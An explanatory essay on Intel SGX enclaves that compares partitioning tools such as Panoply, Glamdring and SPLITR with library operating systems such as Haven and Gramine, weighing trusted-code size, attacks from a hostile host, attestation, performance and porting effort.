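# Library Operating Systems and the Small Trusted Computing Base of Enclaves

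## Enclaves, trusted code and unmodified programs

An enclave is a region of a program's memory that the processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The main example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which first appeared in the company's 6th-generation Core processors. SGX lets people run sensitive computations on computers that someone else controls, such as rented cloud servers. The protection depends on the quality of the code inside the enclave, and SGX's designers expected developers to put little code there. But a library operating system (library OS) adds code to the enclave by rebuilding the functions of an operating system as a library that runs beside the program. A whole existing program can then run in the enclave unchanged, but the owner of the data has to trust much more code.

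In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. Suppose a hospital runs such a service, using a program a few thousand lines long. The program reads and writes files, divides its work among threads that run in parallel, and sends results over a network. On an ordinary machine, the operating system provides the services needed for all three. An enclave provides none of them, because it excludes the operating system. The developers can split the program and leave the parts that need those services outside the enclave. Or they can put substitutes for the services inside the enclave, but the hospital would then have to trust that code too, and it may be larger than the program itself.

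### What an enclave keeps out

SGX is designed to protect the secrecy and integrity of an enclave against a powerful attacker. According to *Graphene-SGX*, by Tsai, Porter and Vij, the owner of an enclave need not trust the rest of the program, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones), any other application, or any hardware outside the processor package. The untrusted system software is called the host. The owner must trust the processor, the code in the enclave and a few small enclaves that Intel supplies. SGX does not guarantee availability, because the host can always refuse to run the program. The paper also does not cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing.

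Enclave code and data sit in 4 KB pages in a reserved part of memory called the enclave page cache. On each access to a page, the processor checks that it is executing enclave code, that the page belongs to that enclave, and that the page's permissions allow the access, as Baumann, Peinado and Hunt explain in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*. The data is unencrypted in the processor's caches, but the processor encrypts it before it leaves the chip, so someone who probes the memory bus sees only ciphertext. Enclave code can read and write the ordinary memory of the program around it, but it cannot execute code there.

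### Calls across the boundary

A program normally opens a file or a network connection through a system call. To make the call, it executes an instruction that switches the processor into a privileged mode and hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Enclave code must stay in unprivileged mode, so instructions that could change the mode are illegal there. Intel's processor manual (2023) lists SYSCALL and SYSENTER as illegal, along with the instructions for direct input and output. Executing any of these inside an enclave raises an exception.

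Security is another reason for the ban. Intel's *How Do I Use Operating System Capabilities* explains that an enclave cannot use operating system services directly because SGX treats the operating system as untrusted. Calling these services indirectly also lets trusted code check each result before the program acts on it.

An ocall is a call from the enclave out to the host. An ecall goes from the untrusted part of the program into the enclave, and can begin only at one of a fixed set of entry points, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*. To read a patient's file, the enclave code copies its request into ordinary memory, clears any secrets from the processor's registers and leaves the enclave. Untrusted code outside makes the system call, puts the data in ordinary memory and re-enters the enclave, where trusted code copies the data in. The file should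 already be encrypted, because the host handles every byte of it. *Montsalvat* (Yuhala, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that such a switch can take up to 13,100 processor cycles. An enclave also has slots in which threads can run, but the host operating system decides when each thread runs, and a thread that has to wait for another normally needs an ocall.

This leaves the host with a lot of control. Intel warns in its developer guide that the host chooses which ecalls to make, in which order and with which arguments. The host can also skip the work that an ocall requests, for instance by dropping a file write and reporting success.

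### Iago attacks

Checkoway and Shacham's *Iago Attacks* gave that name to attacks in which a hostile kernel misleads a protected program purely through the values it returns from system calls. Their simplest example is the Apache web server handling encrypted connections. The server gathers randomness from the kernel once, at start-up, and then creates several worker processes, each with a copy of the same random pool. To make the workers' random numbers differ, each worker mixes in its own process number and the current time, both of which it gets from the kernel.

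A hostile kernel can replay a customer's encrypted session without reading any protected memory. It records the session with one worker, then opens a connection to a fresh worker and returns the same process ID and time as before. The second worker therefore generates the same "random" number for its connection and accepts the recorded packets as new. If the packets carried an order to transfer money, and the software behind the server has no defence of its own against repeats, the transfer happens twice.

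Trusted code can catch only some false replies by checking them. It can reject a reply that contradicts the request, such as Baumann and colleagues' example of a read that returns more bytes than the program requested. It can't reject a process number just because it repeats, since operating systems do reuse process numbers. Apache relied on the number never repeating, which the system call does not guarantee. Checkoway and Shacham studied an abstract model of a protected process, not SGX, but an enclave that relays system calls to its host faces the same problem.

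### Attestation

Before the hospital sends the key to its images, it needs to know that the right code is running, and on a real SGX processor. It also cannot ship the key inside the program, because untrusted software loads the enclave and can read everything that it loads. Attestation deals with both problems. In outline, the steps in Intel's guide are these:

1. While the host loads the enclave, the processor computes a 256-bit hash of the code and initial data, their position and order, and the permissions of each page. This hash is the measurement. The processor fixes it when loading ends.
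2. The hospital sends a challenge that contains a fresh random number. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains from the processor a report that contains the measurement and is tied to the public key and the random number.
3. A special enclave from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it. The signed version is a quote, which people elsewhere can verify.
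4. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it encrypts its secret with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave holds the private key that undoes this, so the secret can travel through the host.

A matching measurement shows which code the host loaded, but not whether that code is sound. An enclave with a flaw in its image decoder produces a quote just as valid as one from an enclave without the flaw.

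### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the promised secrecy or integrity. Ghosn and Kogias, in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, also count the tools that compile the code and prepare it for loading. Costan and Devadas describe how SGX's attestation covered much less software than that of its predecessors. With the original Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, attestation covered all the software on the computer. With Intel's later Trusted Execution Technology, it covered the contents of a virtual machine. An SGX enclave is meant to contain only the private data and the code that operates on it.

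One reason to keep the trusted computing base small is that less code usually means fewer flaws. Intel's guide calls this "generally accepted" but gives no figures. Another is that people can examine a small program properly, either by audit or by formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the code has some stated property. Even Ghosn and Kogias, who reject code size as a goal, say small enclaves were supposed to make this possible.

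The remaining reason is least privilege, the principle that each piece of code should have only the access its task requires. The code that stores the hospital's encrypted uploads does not need access to a patient's scan. Yuhala and colleagues object to library OSes on this ground, because a library OS brings into the enclave so much code that does not need access to the secrets.

Least privilege matters here because the hardware does not isolate the components of an ordinary enclave from one another. The processor checks whether an access comes from the enclave, but not which function inside it made the access. A library that only parses image headers can therefore read the decryption key. If a malformed image lets an attacker take control of that library, the attacker can read the key too, however careful the cryptographic code is. Intel's guide calls an enclave "a monolithic software entity"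 and warns that a bug in one component may compromise the security of the enclave.

### Scarce memory in early SGX

Early SGX hardware also slowed large enclaves because it had little protected memory. Tsai and colleagues report that version 1 reserved at most 128 MB for the enclave page cache, and Ghosn and Kogias put the working limit at 94 MB. When enclaves outgrew that space, the operating system had to move pages out to ordinary memory and back. The processor encrypted each page on its way out and checked its contents and version number on its return, so that the host could not substitute an old copy. This whole process was slow. Ghosn and Kogias find it unclear whether SGX's preference for small enclaves came from principle or from hardware limits.

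Later server processors removed most of the limit. According to Intel, the maximum was 256 MB until its 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors raised it to 512 GB per socket, or 1 TB on a two-socket machine. Some later models offer only 64 or 128 GB, still hundreds of times the old maximum. The increase came from changing how memory is protected. The older design used a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, to detect tampering, and depended on on-chip structures that could not grow with memory. The newer design has no tree and encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a standard cipher mode.

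Under the newer scheme, only some chips offer a cryptographic check that detects changes to each line of memory (Intel, 2026). However, running a large program in an enclave on a current server now slows it down much less, so the case for a small TCB has to rest on security.

### Four ways to supply what is missing

The hospital's program still lacks files, threads and a network. One remedy is to partition the program so that only the parts that handle secrets run in the enclave. In Costan and Devadas's version of the image service, the enclave holds the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads stays outside, where it can use the operating system as usual. Intel's guide recommends this design, telling developers to identify the secrets, the data structures that hold them and the code that works on those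 structures, and to move those parts into the enclave. This takes work and a good knowledge of the program. Research tools such as Panoply and Glamdring automate part of it, but developers still have to mark what needs protection, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers*.

A shim is a thin layer in the enclave that passes requests to the host and checks the replies. It works well with partitioning. Montsalvat, which Yuhala and colleagues built to partition Java programs, includes a shim that relays the library calls an enclave cannot serve. The alternative is to include the library in the enclave. According to Intel's guide, this enlarges the TCB, while a shim slows the calls down. A shim also leaves the program dependent on the host's answers, so the designer has to consider Iago attacks for every kind of request the shim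 forwards.

Bigger programs need much more from an operating system. Tsai and colleagues found that even the runtime of the statistics language R, with a simple analytics package, required dozens of system calls, including those that create new processes and start other programs. Existing programs also load code while they run, change the permissions on their memory and handle their own faults, all of which the first version of SGX made difficult.

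A library OS handles most of this work inside the enclave. It can keep its own encrypted file system on the host's disk, manage its own memory and coordinate its own threads, and it relies on the host for a smaller set of basic operations. Haven did this for Windows programs, and Gramine (formerly Graphene-SGX) does it for Linux programs. Developers call this approach lift-and-shift because they move a whole existing program into the enclave without rewriting it. The TCB then includes both the library OS and the entire program.

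A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) allows lift-and-shift on a larger scale. The processor protects a whole virtual machine, including its kernel, from the hypervisor and the cloud operator. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP provide such machines. System calls work as usual because the kernel that handles them is inside the protected area. The host still controls the devices, however, and can send false input through them. This approach has the largest TCB of the four, since it includes both the kernel and the firmware that starts it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Customers seem willing to accept this. Ghosn and Kogias report that confidential VMs have become the preferred approach and that, in practice, concern for a small TCB has largely faded.

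## The case for trusting only a small part of the program

Most of the code in an ordinary program never needs access to secrets. For example, if the code that stores a hospital's encrypted uploads runs outside the enclave, an attacker who takes over that code gets only ciphertext.

In *Glamdring*, Lind, Priebe and colleagues (2017) ask how little of a program has to go inside an enclave to protect its sensitive data. They count code as sensitive if it handles that data or can indirectly affect its secrecy or integrity. Like Yuhala and colleagues, they object to library OSes on grounds of least privilege.

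One way to keep enclaves small is to restrict the kind of program they run. VC3, a system for large data-analysis jobs, allows enclave code only two calls to the outside, one to read encrypted records and one to write them. Two calls are easy to guard, but few existing programs could work with only those. Panoply and Glamdring, two research tools from 2017, are designed for existing programs. Panoply keeps the enclave small mainly by leaving out operating-system code, while Glamdring leaves out parts of the program itself.

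### Panoply: let the host do the work

In *PANOPLY*, Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues call their approach "delegate-rather-than-emulate". A library OS would handle files, networking and scheduling inside the enclave, but Panoply leaves them to the host's operating system and uses a shim to check the answers. Panoply intercepts the program's calls to the standard C library, so even that library stays outside the enclave. Shinde and colleagues argue that emulation would add no security, because a hostile host can mount the same attacks through the narrower set of calls that a library OS makes to it.

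Most of the checks are simple. Of the 309 system calls examined, 205 return only zero or an error number, and the other 104 return an integer. The shim checks that an error number is one the call can produce and that an integer lies in the valid range. A few calls return structures that contain pointers, and the developer has to supply limits for those. These checks catch malformed results but miss plausible false ones, such as the repeated process number in the attack on Apache.

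Panoply also has to supply features that SGX supports poorly. An enclave has a fixed number of thread slots, but a busy web server may need more threads at any moment. When the slots run out, Panoply starts another enclave with the same code, and a separate enclave manages the variables that the threads share. When a program copies itself into a second process, as many Linux servers do, Panoply starts a new enclave and by default sends it all of the parent's data.

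### Microns, and the calls between them

Panoply runs each protected unit, called a micron (short for micro-container), in its own enclave. The developer labels each function with the micron that should run it, and Panoply builds the microns and the code that connects them. The processor isolates enclaves from one another, so code in one micron can't read another micron's secrets, whereas it could if both shared a single enclave.

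But microns can communicate with each other only through the host, which can interfere. For example, the database client FreeTDS uses a certificate manager to check whether a remote database's certificate is valid before trusting the database. If the two run in separate enclaves, the host can defeat this check without breaking into either one. FreeTDS first makes a call that registers its checking function. If the host silently drops that call, the check never runs and FreeTDS accepts an invalid certificate. The host can also let the check run, discard the answer "false" and deliver a "true" that it recorded earlier.

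Panoply's microns therefore attest one another at the start, encrypt and authenticate every message, and accept calls only from microns with permission to make them. Each pair of microns starts from a random 128-bit number and increments it with every call, so that the receiver can detect replays. The receiver acknowledges each call, and the sender stops if it gets no valid acknowledgement. According to Shinde and colleagues, the host can then halt the program but can't make it take a path the original program would not have taken.

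This approach was tested on four programs. One was Tor, an anonymity network that relies on nine directory servers to vote on which relays to accept. With each server's logic in a micron, hostile operating systems on eight of the nine should be able to shut the network down but not get a blacklisted relay accepted. The test itself used three directory servers and three relays, all on one machine. Another program, the web server H2O, keeps its private-key operations apart from the rest of the server to guard against flaws like Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in the OpenSSL cryptographic library that leaked servers' private keys.

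| Program | What the microns hold | Lines changed | Extra CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | The logic of each directory server | 2,685 | 48% |
| H2O | Private-key operations; the rest of the server | 154 | 34% |
| FreeTDS | The database client; the certificate manager | 473 | 1% |
| OpenSSL | File input and output; the OpenSSL library | 307 | 13% |
| Average | | 905 | 24% |

Tor accounts for most of the average porting effort. The other three programs needed about 311 changed lines each.

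The 24% figure understates the slowdown relative to the unprotected program, because its baseline already includes the time spent creating and destroying empty enclaves. H2O served 200-byte pages at about 70% of its unprotected rate, but 6 KB pages at only about a quarter of it, since Panoply has to copy every byte across the enclave boundary. In tests with OpenSSL, Panoply's overhead was also 5–10% higher than that of the library OS Graphene-SGX. Shinde and colleagues accept this because they prioritized a small TCB over speed.

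In Panoply, the developer chooses where to split the program. In the case studies, most of each program went into microns, and the enclaves held between 257,000 and 436,000 lines of program and library code. Panoply reduced the trusted code by leaving out the operating system. Anyone who wants to trust less of the program itself needs a way to find the sensitive part.

### Glamdring: follow the secrets through the code

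Glamdring automates that search for programs written in C. Lind and colleagues' main example is Memcached, a server that keeps key-value pairs in memory so that other programs can fetch them quickly. They want to protect the pairs from a host that tries to read or change them.

The developer first marks where sensitive data enters and leaves the program. Memcached needs two such annotations, one on the variable that holds a client's command and one on the buffer that holds the reply. Marking the raw network input would be simpler, but then all network data would count as sensitive. Glamdring assumes that the client encrypts and signs the sensitive parts of each request, so the client software must also change.

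Next, Glamdring builds a graph of the program. Each point is a statement, and a link runs from one statement to another if the first affects the second, either through data or by deciding whether it runs. The tool makes two searches of this graph:

1. For secrecy, it starts where the command enters and follows the links forward. This finds every statement that might handle the command or anything derived from it.
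2. For integrity, it starts where the reply leaves and follows the links backward. This finds every statement that might influence the reply.

It doesn't have to search backward from the command, which the client's signature already protects, or forward from the reply, which the enclave encrypts before sending it out.

Glamdring puts a whole function in the enclave if the function contains any of the sensitive statements found. This includes some code that isn't sensitive, but it places the boundary at function calls, which are easy to convert into ecalls and ocalls. Glamdring then runs a typical workload, counts how often the program crosses the boundary, and moves a few more functions inside where that would reduce crossings. With Memcached, moving one function cut the ocalls per read request from 18 to 2 and per write request from 34 to 2.

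Finally, a compiler writes two versions of the source code, one for the enclave and one for the outside. It inserts decryption where the command enters and encryption where the reply leaves.

The generated code also needs runtime checks, because the analysis makes assumptions about code that the host controls. Lind and colleagues give the example of a debugging flag. If the flag is 1, the program dumps sensitive data without protecting it. The source code sets the flag to 0 and never changes it, so the analysis ignores the dangerous branch and leaves the flag outside the enclave. But a hostile host can set it to 1, so Glamdring adds a check inside the enclave that the flag is still 0. It adds similar checks on pointers, so that the host can't swap a pointer to one piece of enclave memory for a pointer to another. A counter in each client message prevents the host from replaying old requests.

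### What ends up inside

For Memcached, the enclave contains the functions that interpret commands, manage the memory where key-value pairs are stored, and compute the hashes used to locate them. Thread start-up, network input and output, signal handling and string utilities stay outside. The enclave holds 40% of the lines of code.

That percentage covers both Memcached and libevent, the library it uses to watch network connections. Only 14% of libevent's functions go inside the enclave, compared with 87% of Memcached's own. A key-value store does little except handle keys and values, so when those are secret, most of its code has to go inside.

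LibreSSL, a cryptographic library, needs a smaller share of its code in the enclave. Lind and colleagues used it to sign certificates and protected only the signing key. The enclave contains the random number generator, the RSA and large-number arithmetic, and the certificate code, while the code for secure connections and several unrelated ciphers stay outside. The trusted share is 22%, compared with 38% for Digital Bitbox, a bitcoin wallet. Both figures count only the application's code, not the support code that Glamdring and Intel's development kit add to the enclave.

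The split programs ran at 0.3 to 0.8 times their native speed. Memcached slowed the most, from at least 530,000 requests a second to 160,000, mainly because of the overhead of entering and leaving the enclave. LibreSSL went from 63 signatures a second on each core to 36, and calls to one arithmetic function caused 95% of its enclave crossings. Partitioning a program is not always faster than running all of it in the enclave. Unpartitioned Memcached ran faster under SCONE, a whole-program system that avoids most exits, than Glamdring's version did, but it ran slower under Graphene-SGX.

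### Java programs and provable splits

Glamdring's method doesn't carry over to Java, whose programs normally need a large runtime system. Montsalvat asks the developer to label whole classes as trusted or untrusted. Yuhala and colleagues consider this more natural than labelling variables or methods, and it avoids a computationally heavy analysis of how data moves within a class. In their example, the bank account class is trusted and the person class is not. A person object outside the enclave holds a proxy for an account, which forwards each method call to the real account inside.

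Java also deletes objects automatically once nothing refers to them. Montsalvat has to coordinate this across the boundary, or the enclave might delete an account object that a person object outside still refers to. The tool compiles the program ahead of time and includes only the methods the program might call, so the enclave doesn't need a full Java virtual machine. PalDB, a data store, ran up to 6.6 times faster than with the whole program and a Java virtual machine in the enclave, and GraphChi, which processes large graphs, ran up to 2.2 times faster.

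In *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM*, Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) present SPLITR, the most recent tool. They point out that Glamdring and similar tools for real programs give no formal guarantee, and they designed SPLITR to put partitioning on a formal basis. It works on the intermediate code that the LLVM compiler produces from C, C++ or Rust. A companion tool, Inferno, uses a few annotations to infer which other values are secret. It needed at most one annotation for each level of secrecy and handled every test program, including OpenSSL with roughly 426,000 instructions, in under ten minutes.

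The guarantee is noninterference, which means that if two runs of a program start with the same host memory but different secrets, the host's memory looks the same throughout both runs. The host therefore learns nothing about the secrets by watching its memory. Real programs usually have to reveal something, such as whether a password was correct. For those, Nuzzo and colleagues prove a weaker property, under which the host learns only what the program deliberately releases.

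SPLITR also lets the developer choose what to minimise. For a small program that checks one-time passwords, the smallest enclave has 635 instructions and needs 53 crossings, while an enclave of 733 instructions needs only one. How much code partitioning can remove varies widely between programs. In LibreSSL, only 137 of about 276,000 instructions handle private data directly, though the enclave has to hold more than those. In a small compression program, 89% of instructions handle private data directly, so partitioning can remove little.

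Performance was just as uneven. Memcached ran at close to native speed, while very short programs ran about 40 times slower because of the fixed overhead of using an enclave. LibreSSL ran about 12 times slower because it stores large numbers in nested structures that are hard to copy across the boundary.

The proof covers a model of the program, and SPLITR doesn't yet enforce all of the model's assumptions. In the model, a program stops if pointer arithmetic crosses from public memory into secret memory. SPLITR adds no such check, so a buffer overflow could still break the guarantee. Nuzzo and colleagues also haven't proved that the split program computes the same results as the original, although their tests suggest that it does.

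### Trusting the annotations and the analysis

All these tools depend on a person to say what is secret. If a developer overlooks a place where a secret enters the program, Glamdring may leave the code that handles it outside the enclave. Shinde and colleagues say they "blindly trust" the analyst's annotations. Liu and colleagues add that marking the data is hard for maintainers without a security background.

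Lind and colleagues reply that the right places to annotate are often easy to recognise, because they are well-known library functions for input and output. The small number of annotations supports their claim. A reviewer can check two marked lines in Memcached far more easily than the whole server. But someone still has to decide what counts as a secret, because no tool can make that decision.

The analysis is harder because no algorithm can determine exactly what every pointer in a C program may point to. Glamdring therefore puts a function inside the enclave if it might access a secret. When the source code of an external library is missing, Glamdring assumes that every output depends on every input. These assumptions may make the enclave larger than necessary, but they don't expose data as long as the analysis covers every case. However, real code contains things the analysis can't handle.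 Lind and colleagues, for example, had to compile LibreSSL without its hand-written assembly code because their analysis did not support it.

Developers who split programs by hand have no such analysis, and they make mistakes. *DITING* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied ten projects for TrustZone, Arm's technology for separating a secure side of the processor from the normal one. Eight sent unencrypted data out of the secure side, five failed to check their inputs properly, and three worked directly on memory that the normal side could change at any time. A typical input error is to check a buffer's size on the normal side and then trust that size on the secure side. An attacker who controls the normal side can change the size after the check.

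These counts probably overstate the danger. The rule treats unencrypted output as an error, and Ma and colleagues' example is a program that reveals an internal counter, which is much less serious than leaking a key. But the input errors do give attackers a way in, and each exists because someone split the program into trusted and untrusted parts.

A larger study, *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), inspected 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone and found insecure coding in 61 of them, about a quarter. Its search terms, such as "ecall" and "ocall", favoured programs that developers split by hand, and it had no comparison group of whole programs on a library OS. Some of the faults, such as secret keys written into the source code, would be just as harmful in an unsplit program. The study therefore shows that hand-split enclave code is often insecure,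 but it does not establish that partitioning is the cause.

### Porting and upkeep

Splitting a program also creates ongoing work. A new version may send a secret through a function that used to be harmless, so someone has to repeat the analysis and review the annotations. The partitioning tool needs upkeep too. Panoply ran on a beta version of Intel's development kit, and Shinde and colleagues had to patch both the kit and the Linux SGX driver to let programs create new processes.

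The partitioners' best reply is automation, and it has become stronger since 2017. Inferno takes ten minutes on OpenSSL, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis for every release. Language models can now do some of the repair as well. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TEERepair, which fixes the three kinds of error that DITING detects. It has a repair template for each kind, such as a size check before a copy. A language model reads the surrounding code and fills in the details, including which buffer to check and against what limit. The tool then runs the detector again and generates a client program to test the result.

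TEERepair fixed 87.6% of 89 known errors. Ma and colleagues also sent five repairs to the maintainers of real projects, who had accepted two by the time of writing. The tool is useful for fixing known kinds of mistakes at an existing boundary, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether it could help developers decide where the boundary should go.

Few people seem to be maintaining the original tools. Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey lists both Panoply and Glamdring as inactive, meaning that their public code hadn't changed for more than a year. SGX-LKL, a library OS, was also inactive, but Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, all library OSes for SGX, were still active. Research software is often abandoned, which doesn't refute the idea behind it, and SPLITR shows that work on partitioning continues. However, a hospital that wanted to split its image service today would probably have to rely on a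 new research prototype or do the work by hand.

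## The case for running the whole program on a library OS

The builders of library OSes expect that the owners of most existing programs will never rewrite them for enclaves. Microsoft, which promotes Gramine to its cloud customers, considers writing a new application or porting an old one by hand infeasible in many real cases. Sometimes the owner can't even recompile the program, because the source code of old programs is often unavailable, as Shanker, Joseph and Ganapathy (2020) note in *An Evaluation of Methods to Port Legacy Code to SGX Enclaves*. Of the three approaches they compared, only a library OS works without source code. Such a program usually has to run either in a large enclave or outside any enclave, where its data is open to the cloud operator.

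Tsai and colleagues accept that splitting a program can improve its security, but they write that "we must not let the perfect be the enemy of the good". Ordinary operating systems have a poor security record, so many users would benefit from SGX right away. They plan to get large programs running in enclaves quickly and let developers reduce the trusted code later.

Baumann and colleagues designed Haven to make a cloud customer about as safe as someone who keeps their own server in a locked cage at a data centre, where the provider supplies only power, cooling and a network connection. They say their goal "is not to minimise the TCB". However large the enclave is, Haven is meant to protect against two threats: a cloud employee with administrator rights or physical access, and a government subpoena served on the provider. The customer also chooses all the code in the enclave and can inspect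 or update it, which isn't true of the provider's hypervisor.

This argument is much weaker against an attacker who reaches the program over the network. Baumann, Peinado and Hunt (2014) describe the goal in their talk slides as running unmodified applications "bugs and all". A malformed image that could take over the program on the hospital's own server can probably do the same in Haven.

### How Haven runs a Windows program

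Haven was the first system to protect unmodified programs in this way. Its library OS comes from Drawbridge, a version of Windows 8 reworked into a set of libraries. A shield module sits below the library OS, still inside the enclave, and handles all dealings with the host through just 22 calls.

The shield makes every decision it can inside the enclave, and the host only supplies physical resources. When the program requests memory, for example, the shield picks the address and the host provides a page to put there. If the host picked the address, it could choose one already in use and corrupt the program's data. The enclave then uses an SGX instruction to confirm that the host made the right change.

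Haven keeps files on an encrypted virtual disk with its own file system. The host sees reads and writes of numbered blocks, but not the names or sizes of files. A Merkle tree over the blocks lets the shield detect tampering. But the host can still stop the enclave and restart it with an older copy of the whole disk. The program then gets data that is consistent but out of date. Baumann and colleagues had not finished a defence against this.

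Haven predates SGX hardware, so Baumann and colleagues ran it on an Intel emulator to check that it worked, then estimated its speed on an ordinary computer by adding delays. Assuming that SGX instructions take at least 10,000 processor cycles, they estimated that Microsoft's SQL Server database and the Apache web server would run 31–54% slower in Haven than in a virtual machine. The prototype left out the attestation step and sent the disk's key unencrypted.

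As first specified, SGX did not report page faults to the enclave, although ordinary programs rely on handling them, for instance to grow their stacks. Intel revised the specification to fix this and other problems that Haven exposed.

### Reading one file in Gramine

Unlike Haven, Gramine usually leaves files on the host's own file system and checks them one at a time. Suppose the hospital's image program reads a settings file that never changes. In the 2017 design, this happens as follows:

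1. The program calls the C library to open the file. Gramine's version of the C library then calls the library OS as an ordinary function, so it doesn't need the forbidden system-call instruction and control stays inside the enclave.
2. The library OS looks for the file in the manifest, a signed configuration file that lists what the program may use. If the file isn't there, the program can't open it.
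3. The enclave asks the host to place the file's contents in ordinary memory, specifying the exact starting position and length.
4. Trusted code copies the contents into the enclave and computes a hash of the whole file. If this doesn't match the hash in the manifest, the open fails. The code also hashes each 64 KB chunk and keeps these hashes in a Merkle tree.
5. When the program reads part of the file, the library OS copies in the chunks it needs, checks them against the tree and passes the requested bytes to the program.

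The enclave has to copy the data before checking it. Otherwise the host could change the file after the check, just as an attacker could change the buffer sizes in the TrustZone projects that Ma and colleagues studied. The precise request in step 3 also helps because the host has only one acceptable answer, whereas an ordinary read may return fewer bytes than the program asked for.

These checks slow down file access. Opening a 4 MB file took 21 milliseconds, compared with less than a microsecond on Linux, which doesn't normally read a file's contents when opening it. Reading 4 KB took 16.9 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 on Linux.

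A fixed hash can't protect a file that changes, such as a patient's record, so Gramine offers encrypted files. The manifest can also allow files with no check. This may be acceptable for output, but it lets the host alter those files.

### The signed manifest

SGX measures only what the host loads before the enclave starts. But more than 99% of the programs in a Linux distribution such as Ubuntu load libraries at run time, so the measurement alone would miss much of their code.

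Gramine solves this with a chain of hashes. The enclave initially contains a shielding library, the program's executable file and the manifest, and the processor measures all of them. The manifest holds the hashes of the other components. Before loading another library, the shielding library hashes it and compares the result with the manifest. If the host has swapped the file, the hashes differ and the shielding library refuses to load it. The host could edit the manifest to match, but that would change the measurement, and the hospital would notice before sending its key.

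The hospital can therefore check the program, its libraries, the library OS and the main settings by comparing one number. The settings include the enclave's size, the number of threads and whether debugging output is on. In Haven, the measurement covers only the shield and some parameters the customer chooses. The customer relies on the encrypted disk for the rest, since the host can't put a different program on it without the key.

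Gramine's approach adds maintenance work because whenever the hospital updates a library, it has to sign a new manifest and give the new measurement to everyone who checks it.

The manifest can also contain mistakes, such as letting the host supply the program's command-line arguments. Hosts normally do this, but the arguments might turn on a setting that writes private data to a log. Gramine's *Manifest syntax* warns that accepting arguments from the host is "insecure in almost all cases", and developers who want to accept them anyway must set an option with "insecure" in its name. It is safer to put the arguments in a file that Gramine checks or decrypts.

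Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues say in *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* that writing a manifest may be one of the hardest parts of adopting Gramine. The project therefore provides a tool that generates the manifest from a Docker image, a common way of packaging a program with everything it needs.

### SCONE and Occlum

SCONE puts a modified C library inside the enclave and forwards system calls to the host. It encrypts files and network traffic by default. Kowalczyk and colleagues call it a library OS, but Shanker and colleagues put it in a separate category because it leaves most operating-system work to the host. Developers have to rebuild their programs to use SCONE, and its source code isn't public.

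Occlum is a library OS written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It differs most from Gramine in how it runs programs with several processes. When a program copies itself into a second process, Gramine creates another enclave. The two enclaves attest each other, and the first sends a copy of its memory over an encrypted connection. In Tsai and colleagues' tests, this took 0.8 to 2.7 seconds, depending on how much memory the process used. Occlum instead runs all the processes in a single enclave and uses software checks or a processor feature to keep them apart.

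The drawback is that developers must recompile their programs for Occlum. Rust protects only the library OS, so a C program running on it can still have memory errors.

### Porting five programs in three ways

To test how much work each approach takes, Shanker and colleagues tried to move five whole programs into enclaves using Graphene-SGX, Panoply and Porpoise, their own reimplementation of SCONE. The programs were the compression tool bzip2, Memcached, OpenSSL, H2O and CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

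| Program | Graphene-SGX | Porpoise | Panoply | Lines added to split it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | Worked | Worked | Worked, 149 lines changed | 29 |
| Memcached | Worked | Worked | Failed | Not tried |
| OpenSSL | Worked | Worked | Worked, using Panoply's own port | 8 |
| H2O | Worked | Worked | Worked, using Panoply's own port | Not tried |
| CPython | Worked | Worked | Not tried | 277 |

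Running a program on Graphene-SGX required only writing a manifest for it. Porpoise required recompiling the program against its C library. Panoply was much harder to use because it needs a wrapper for every library function that a program calls outside the enclave, and the prototype covered only about 250 of the C library's roughly 2,000 functions. bzip2 needed ten more wrappers. Memcached still didn't run with 30 more, partly because libevent passes nested data structures that are hard to copy across the enclave boundary.

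Some of the trouble came from the prototype, which mixed code from two incompatible C libraries. But the approach itself requires many wrappers, which developers have to keep updating as the libraries change. Shanker and colleagues also found that Panoply's public code lacked the checks on host replies that its paper describes, so even the ports that worked were missing part of the promised protection.

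The experiment was small, and the team tested the ported programs on only a few workloads. It still supports the library-OS builders' main claim about effort, because researchers who knew SGX well failed to port a widely used program to Panoply, while a manifest was enough to run it on Graphene-SGX.

Shanker and colleagues then considered a developer who later wants only part of the program in the enclave. In three programs, they chose the sensitive functions by hand and counted the lines of code needed to connect them to the rest of the program. On Porpoise, OpenSSL's key generation needed 8 lines and the core of the Python interpreter needed 277. These counts don't include the work of deciding which functions are sensitive, which is usually the harder part.

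Graphene-SGX made it easiest to get a program into an enclave but hardest to move part of it back out, and Shanker and colleagues didn't attempt the latter. Graphene-SGX starts every program at one fixed entry point, so code outside the enclave cannot directly call a single function inside. A developer would have to modify Graphene-SGX itself or split the program into two processes that exchange messages, and they considered either change too invasive.

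### How much slower programs run

Tsai and colleagues measured ordinary Linux programs on early SGX hardware:

| Program | Performance on Graphene-SGX compared with Linux |
|---|---|
| Lighttpd web server | Almost the same peak throughput |
| Apache web server | 26% lower peak throughput |
| NGINX web server | About a third lower peak throughput |
| R | Less than twice the running time on most of 15 tests |
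| curl download tool | 7–61% longer downloads |
| GCC compiler, small file | 4.1 seconds instead of 0.2 |
| GCC compiler, large file | 53.1 seconds instead of 17.2 |

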